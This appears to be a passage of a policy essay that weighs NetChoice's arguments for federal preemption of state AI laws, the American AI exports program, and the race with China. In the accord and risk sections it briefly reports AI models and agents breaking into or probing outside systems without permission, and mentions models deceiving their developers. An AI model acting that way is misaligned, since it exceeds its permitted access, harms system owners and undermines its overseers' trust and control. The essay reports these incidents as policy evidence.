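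CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

Hedger's best example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. If a state with the opposite politics punished what Colorado allowed, a company might have to build different products for the two states. That would be a true conflict, but he names no state that has passed such a law. In July 2026 he was still asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to identify conflicting state mandates. NetChoice would be much more convincing if it published a list of them itself.

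### The push for preemption

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. NetChoice urged the Senate to keep this "temporary pause," which it said would let startups focus on development and give the federal government time to work out a national approach. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause from the bill.

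Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*). It also directed officials to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and asked federal agencies to look for ways to override such laws under their existing powers. NetChoice applauded the order the same day. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

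In a legislative blueprint sent to Congress on 20 March 2026, the White House said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or to penalize developers when someone else uses their product to break the law. *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (Kim and O'Brien, 2026) reported that states would keep their general laws on fraud and on protecting children and consumers. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, objected that workers needed far more than the retraining the blueprint offered. The blueprint also left out catastrophic risk, the subject of the three frontier laws it would displace.

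According to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026), the White House was offering by June to support new online safety laws, including the Kids Online Safety Act and federal age verification, if Congress would preempt state AI laws. That would be awkward for NetChoice, which regularly sues over age-check laws and has funded a group that opposed the act.

The executive order had also told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and the agency published a draft statement in July. In reply, NetChoice (2026) supported the goal but warned that "non-binding guidance cannot substitute for true legal preemption." Hedger, who signed the comment, pointed out that the FTC's governing statute has no express preemption clause and that, after *Loper Bright*, courts will not defer to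 the agency's view of its own power. A company that relied on the statement could still lose to a state attorney general. The FTC could also take action against a company for doing what a state requires.

Hedger asked the FTC to protect companies that follow state laws in good faith, and to send Congress a report recommending a national standard with an express preemption clause. He also noted that the Justice Department avoided the preemption argument when it joined a suit against Colorado by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. His legal analysis is good, and more candid than NetChoice's December 2025 press release, which said that the order itself "would preempt" burdensome state rules.

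It is also compatible with DelBianco's 2024 warning about voluntary guidance, which may sway a court but can't cancel a state statute.

The bill closest to what NetChoice wants is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments nationally, and as introduced it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. But on 19 November Trahan announced a rewrite that would make the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would stay in force. As with privacy, a federal minimum would not give NetChoice the single standard it wants.

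### The September 2026 accord

In September 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside computer systems without permission, including government websites in OpenAI's case. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord. The companies promised internal controls, oversight teams, independent auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That month, Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

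Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to NetChoice, but neither DelBianco nor NetChoice seems to have responded publicly to the accord. The accord's signatories can hardly object to outside audits in principle, which weakens the case against the strictest duty in the Illinois law. The state laws could also make the accord partly enforceable, because a state can fine a company for breaking promises it has written into its published framework.

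The reporting duties, however, would probably not have covered the September break-ins, because a critical safety incident generally requires a death, an injury or catastrophic damage, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The laws are therefore less burdensome than NetChoice suggests, but they also protect less than their supporters might hope.

The November 2026 midterms gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January 2027, and 30 governorships. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect states may move faster than Congress. As of early December, Congress has passed neither a preemption of state AI laws nor national rules for frontier models.

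### Whether a pause would leave a gap

The states mainly argue that somebody has to act. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported. Bores would also prefer a federal law, but told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opposed the 2025 moratorium even though state laws would apply to his company. He wrote that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the country with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop." The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes him alongside the National Conference of State Legislatures and the Teamsters union.

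Events over the last 17 months support Amodei's position. If the Senate had kept the moratorium, California's law would probably be unenforceable today, and Congress would have put nothing in its place. A pause would also have removed much of the industry's reason to accept a federal law with real duties.

NetChoice replies that there is no gap, because there is "already applicable law and a cop on the beat," the FTC. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had used the same image against Trump's order, saying that "families need every cop on the beat." The FTC can punish a company that lies about its safety tests, but its power over deception does not require a company to run those tests or to report a near-disaster.

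A better argument for federal control is that the strictest state can set the rules for people who can't vote there. The frontier laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, and a developer will usually release the same model nationwide. This is a good reason for Congress to pass a national law, but not to suspend the state laws before it does.

### Existing state law and preemption

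DelBianco's argument for relying on existing law depends partly on state law. Defamation and "false light," which he listed in 2024, are state-law claims, and so are most negligence suits. New Hampshire prosecuted the maker of the fake Biden call under its own election laws. It may seem odd to rely on state law while asking Congress to displace it.

NetChoice can answer that it wants to displace only laws written specially for AI, while general laws continue to apply to everyone. This position is coherent, and the White House blueprint makes roughly the same distinction, but it is harder to maintain in practice. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, warned that the 2025 moratorium would undo state bans on pornographic deepfakes. A year earlier, Szabo had told Congress that existing law had gaps in that same area.

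The blueprint's protection for developers is a bigger problem for DelBianco's argument, which relies on existing law. A victim of an AI-assisted crime might now sue the developer for negligence under general state law. If Congress barred states from penalizing developers for other people's crimes, and courts read that to include such suits, the ban would remove some of the existing law. Hedger's complaint about vagueness also applies to negligence law, which depends on the word "reasonable" even more than the RAISE Act did.

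## AI exports and the argument about China

DelBianco welcomed a federal program to sell American AI abroad, warning in a NetChoice statement that "a month of regulatory hesitation can lead to a decade of lost progress." He added that if America does not supply the world with AI tools built on free enterprise and free expression, the Chinese Communist Party will step in and export "digital authoritarianism."

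The statement is undated. It calls the program "newly announced," which best fits October 2025, when the Commerce Department launched it, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. But the statement could also date from spring 2026, because the department announced another phase that March in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), and the statement was online by 5 April.

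### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the AI export program in July 2025. One aim, according to the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Consortia of companies offer foreign buyers "full-stack" packages, which contain all the hardware, data systems, models, security and applications a customer needs to run AI.

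Consortia could apply from April to June 2026. They had to name their target markets, describe any federal help they wanted and explain how the package served the national interest, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that the department received 78 applications, three times as many as it had expected.

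In November it chose the first 33 consortia and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. American diplomats will show the packages to foreign governments as a "menu." The chosen consortia get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. In a further phase, companies can apply from 30 November for support for a single deal without offering the full stack.

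DelBianco praised the program for "streamlining the path" to foreign markets. Its faster reviews do that, but much of the program is government help for selected companies. This help can include loans and guarantees, and the packages must still comply with export controls, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). In another NetChoice statement, DelBianco also welcomed the Genesis Mission, a federal AI research effort. He evidently does not object to government involvement in AI when it takes the form of support.

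It is also unclear how much the program adds. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that it could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway.

### The argument in 2014, 2024 and 2025

DelBianco had already used the China argument in his 2024 comment to NIST. He wrote that burdensome rules would discourage investment and that the slowdown could allow "other nations, such as China, to surpass the United States." In the conclusion, NetChoice warned that losing the race would leave AI's future "in the hands of authoritarian regimes."

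In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American models on many reasoning tests. DelBianco's colleague Hedger agreed with Trump that the release was a "wakeup call" and wrote that China had "rapidly closed the gap." During the debate over the 2025 moratorium, Amy Bos, another colleague, said in NetChoice's *Senate* that conflicting state laws would "hand an edge to foreign competitors like China."

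In 2014 DelBianco wanted the United States to give up its special role in the internet's address system, partly because that role helped China argue for government control. On AI, he wants the United States to extend its lead and be wary of new safeguards. These positions are compatible because China could gain control of the address system through diplomacy but has to win AI customers in a market. But his earlier point that other countries resent depending on Washington matters a great deal for AI exports.

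The China argument against regulation needs four premises:

- Rules slow American developers appreciably.
- The delay lets Chinese developers catch up.
- The leading country decides whose values spread.
- Losing that influence would do more harm than the rules prevent.

### How much rules slow developers

DelBianco does not say which rule caused the hesitation he complains of, or how long it lasted. Because his statement was about exports, he may have been thinking more of export licenses than of safety laws.

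Some regulation suppresses new products. After Europe's general privacy law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half, according to a 2022 study by the economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues. That law applied to almost anyone who handled personal data, including very small developers. Hedger (2025) similarly criticizes Europe's AI Act as "stifling" and "paranoid."

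The American frontier laws are much narrower, and a company can do the publishing and reporting they require while its researchers keep working. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and NetChoice does not seem to have named a model that the law delayed. There also does not seem to be a good measurement of compliance costs so far.

The Trump administration, which runs the exports program, was responsible for the clearest case of government delay in 2026. In June it told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its newest models. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* concluded that the administration had "set fire to its own strategy." Anthropic withdrew one of the models, Fable 5, from all users, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026), a Chinese summary of Axios reporting. The administration and Anthropic had disagreed about whether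 Fable 5 was safe to release.

This episode supports DelBianco's 2024 warning that officials could shut down an AI investment on a whim. But it's a poor argument for relying on existing law to regulate AI, since the administration used existing export powers. A statute specifying when the government may block a model, and on what evidence, might have protected Anthropic better.

### Whether a delay would let China catch up

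Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to 14 months, which is short enough for a long delay to matter.

Suppose the American lead is 30 weeks and a new rule adds three weeks of testing before each release. If researchers keep working on the next model during testing, every American model comes out three weeks late and the lead settles at 27 weeks. If research also stops during testing, a developer that releases four models a year loses 12 weeks a year. The lead would then be gone in two and a half years if Chinese developers keep their pace.

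Whether work stops during a review matters more than how long the review takes. The state frontier laws don't require work to stop during a review. The 2024 NIST draft included halting development as an option, so the argument about China was stronger against that draft, although it was voluntary.

DelBianco doesn't explain how a month's delay could lead to the decade's loss in his slogan, but two mechanisms are plausible. A government that buys a data center and builds its services around it may keep the same supplier for many years, so a company that misses the bid by a month could lose a decade of business. And if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow. The first mechanism is a good reason to process export licenses quickly. The second is more speculative, and would also make a serious mistake by the leading developer more dangerous.

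Much of China's progress depends on factors that have little to do with American safety rules, such as access to advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The US government is now tightening that restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) limits chip exports to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to five countries where the risk of diversion is high, including Malaysia and Singapore.

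Chinese developers also learn from American work. In April 2026 the White House announced measures to stop them from extracting the abilities of American models to build rivals, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) describes how American firms also sell training data to Chinese laboratories, and wants officials to stop these sales under existing law. If American models and data help Chinese developers catch up, faster American progress will partly help them too, and protecting the American lead may take more regulation in some places.

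China has advantages that American AI law can't remove. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and, according to a 2025 Hoover Institution study, more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked abroad. NetChoice has a reasonable point about energy. Hedger objected to a Biden order that opened federal land to data centers but attached conditions on wages, clean energy and where the chips came from. Conditions like these can delay construction of the data centers that developers need to train models.

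China also regulates AI itself. According to Wu's *Techno-Federalism*, a 2025 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, China became the first country to introduce comprehensive AI rules in March 2022. The rules are meant partly to keep AI content in line with "socialist core values." DeepSeek might have moved faster without them, but it closed much of the gap while they were in force.

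Wu also questions the contrast between a fragmented America and a unified China. Chinese local governments carry out AI policy and experiment with their own versions, although Beijing keeps more central control than Washington does. Wu finds that technology companies in both countries increasingly act as co-regulators and use differences between jurisdictions to their advantage. China's system is also becoming more fragmented, which weakens Bos's claim that a patchwork would give China an edge.

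### Whose values spread

DelBianco is right that a model can reflect a government's politics. In September 2025, the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, whose guidance he had opposed, tested DeepSeek's models. They repeated false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models used for comparison.

Chinese models are also spreading. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2025 that Chinese models accounted for about 17 percent of downloads over the previous year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with about 16 percent for American models.

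This is worrying for DelBianco, but it doesn't fit his explanation very well. Chinese models gained these users while American developers were still ahead. People chose them largely because they were free and easy to modify, whereas the leading American companies mostly sold access to models kept on their own servers. Lighter regulation would not by itself change that business decision. Users can also remove some of the models' political bias through retraining. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's model that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China.

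American exports don't necessarily spread free expression either. In November 2026 the United States agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's government restricts political speech, and owning American chips doesn't oblige it to stop. The deal may still keep Qatar from relying on Chinese suppliers, but that strategic gain is different from the one DelBianco describes.

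Foreign buyers also have reason to worry about American control. Chavez (2026) notes in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* that Washington offers its partners AI sovereignty on American terms, while many of them are trying to depend less on the United States. The order against Anthropic made that problem worse. One industry source told Axios that customers abroad would hesitate to buy American AI if Washington could cut off their access at any time.

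In July 2026 China made a major bid to lead the global regulation of AI, according to Ruwitch's *Who should regulate global AI?* (2026). Five months earlier, at a summit in India, the United States had rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Yet Trump's export order says that American "governance models" should be adopted worldwide. NetChoice could answer that light regulation is the American model. But a foreign government worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks would find little in that model to copy and might take China's proposals more seriously, in which case American reluctance to regulate would have helped to create the vacuum for China to fill.

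### What the rules might prevent

Regulation could be worthwhile even if it reduced US influence. Some of the dangers come from American models, so a US lead in AI does not protect anyone from them. Barrett (2026) recalls in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* that AI agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems in July 2026. Anthropic reported in September that criminals and state-backed groups had used its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council the same month that "we could lose control of the future to AI," according to Hendrix (2026) in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*.

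Barrett calls this kind of warning from chief executives misdirection. But the hacking and the misuse do not depend on anyone's predictions.

DelBianco's comparison has to be made separately for each rule. Requiring a company to report a dangerous incident uses up very little of a seven-month lead, so it needs to prevent only a little harm to be worthwhile. A six-month halt in development would use up nearly all of that lead and need a much stronger justification.

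The comparison also changes if both countries slow down. Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate an agreement with Xi Jinping on the development, testing and use of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. If both countries accepted similar limits, neither would have to give up its position. Checking that China complied would be hard, and DelBianco could reasonably refuse to rely on an agreement nobody could verify. But he treats the terms of the race as fixed, although governments can partly change them.

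### Antitrust, mergers and taxes

NetChoice also cites competition with China to support requests that have little to do with AI safety. In a March 2025 comment, Hedger asked the government to settle antitrust cases against large technology companies, relax merger reviews and restore two tax breaks.

Hedger's main antitrust example is Google. The Biden administration had proposed forcing Google to give up its investment in Anthropic, which Hedger put at $3 billion. That would have been a direct intervention in AI, but the Trump administration had dropped the idea before he wrote. He still objected that Google couldn't integrate its AI tightly into its other products, because the proposed remedy limited how far it could favor its own services. Google has an obvious reason to dislike that limit, but it's less clear why it would help China, since it could give other American AI companies a better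 chance of reaching Google's users.

Hedger says that Biden-era changes more than quadrupled merger paperwork and added an estimated $350 million in filing costs. He argues that investors put money into startups partly because a larger company might buy them, so obstacles to mergers reduce investment. That is plausible, but the $350 million estimate covers mergers in general and is little evidence of the effect on AI. NetChoice repeated the antitrust and merger requests when the White House later asked which regulations were holding AI back.

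The tax request is the one most clearly connected to competition with China. Under full expensing, a company that buys $1 billion of servers can deduct the whole cost in the first year instead of spreading it over several. The total deduction is the same, but the company gets the tax savings sooner and can invest them. Congress restored full expensing in July 2025, in the same budget law from which the Senate had removed the AI moratorium.

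These requests are in tension with DelBianco's 2024 objection that Biden's AI order would keep out new competitors and consolidate power "in the hands of a few large tech giants." If such consolidation is a danger, antitrust law is one of the main existing protections against it. NetChoice asks the government to rely on existing law for AI, but it also asks the government to settle these antitrust cases against its members.

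### The critics and the best defense

Critics conclude that the race with China mainly serves the industry. Barrett calls the China argument a "canard." The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* accuses companies of welcoming oversight in general and then fighting specific bills. Its example is SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have required documentation and review for the most advanced models.

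NetChoice's requests give this charge some support. None of the six recommendations in Hedger's comment calls for NetChoice's members to give up anything, such as sales of data or technology to Chinese customers, to slow China down. The China argument could still be right, and Chinese competition is real, as DeepSeek showed. But a lobbyist can attach the argument to almost any request, so each request needs its own evidence that it would affect that competition.

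Adam Thierer, whose definition of permissionless innovation Hedger borrowed, offers a better defense of DelBianco's position. He worries more about the total burden than about any single rule. In testimony to a House committee, he asked members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage who faces "hundreds of different regulatory definitions" along with compliance requirements and threats of liability. Each law might cause only a few days' delay, but together they could stop the company from starting. Nobody would notice the loss, because there would be no delayed product to identify. That is also a partial answer to the objection that NetChoice can't name a model that the state laws held up.

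One could add that Congress can pass a missing safety rule next year, but it can't easily win back foreign customers who have built their systems around Chinese technology. This is the most convincing version of DelBianco's point about a month and a decade. It works less well for the most severe harms, which a later rule can't undo.

In separate testimony, Thierer urged Congress to "act promptly" on a national framework for AI, because he expects the states to keep importing European-style rules if it doesn't.
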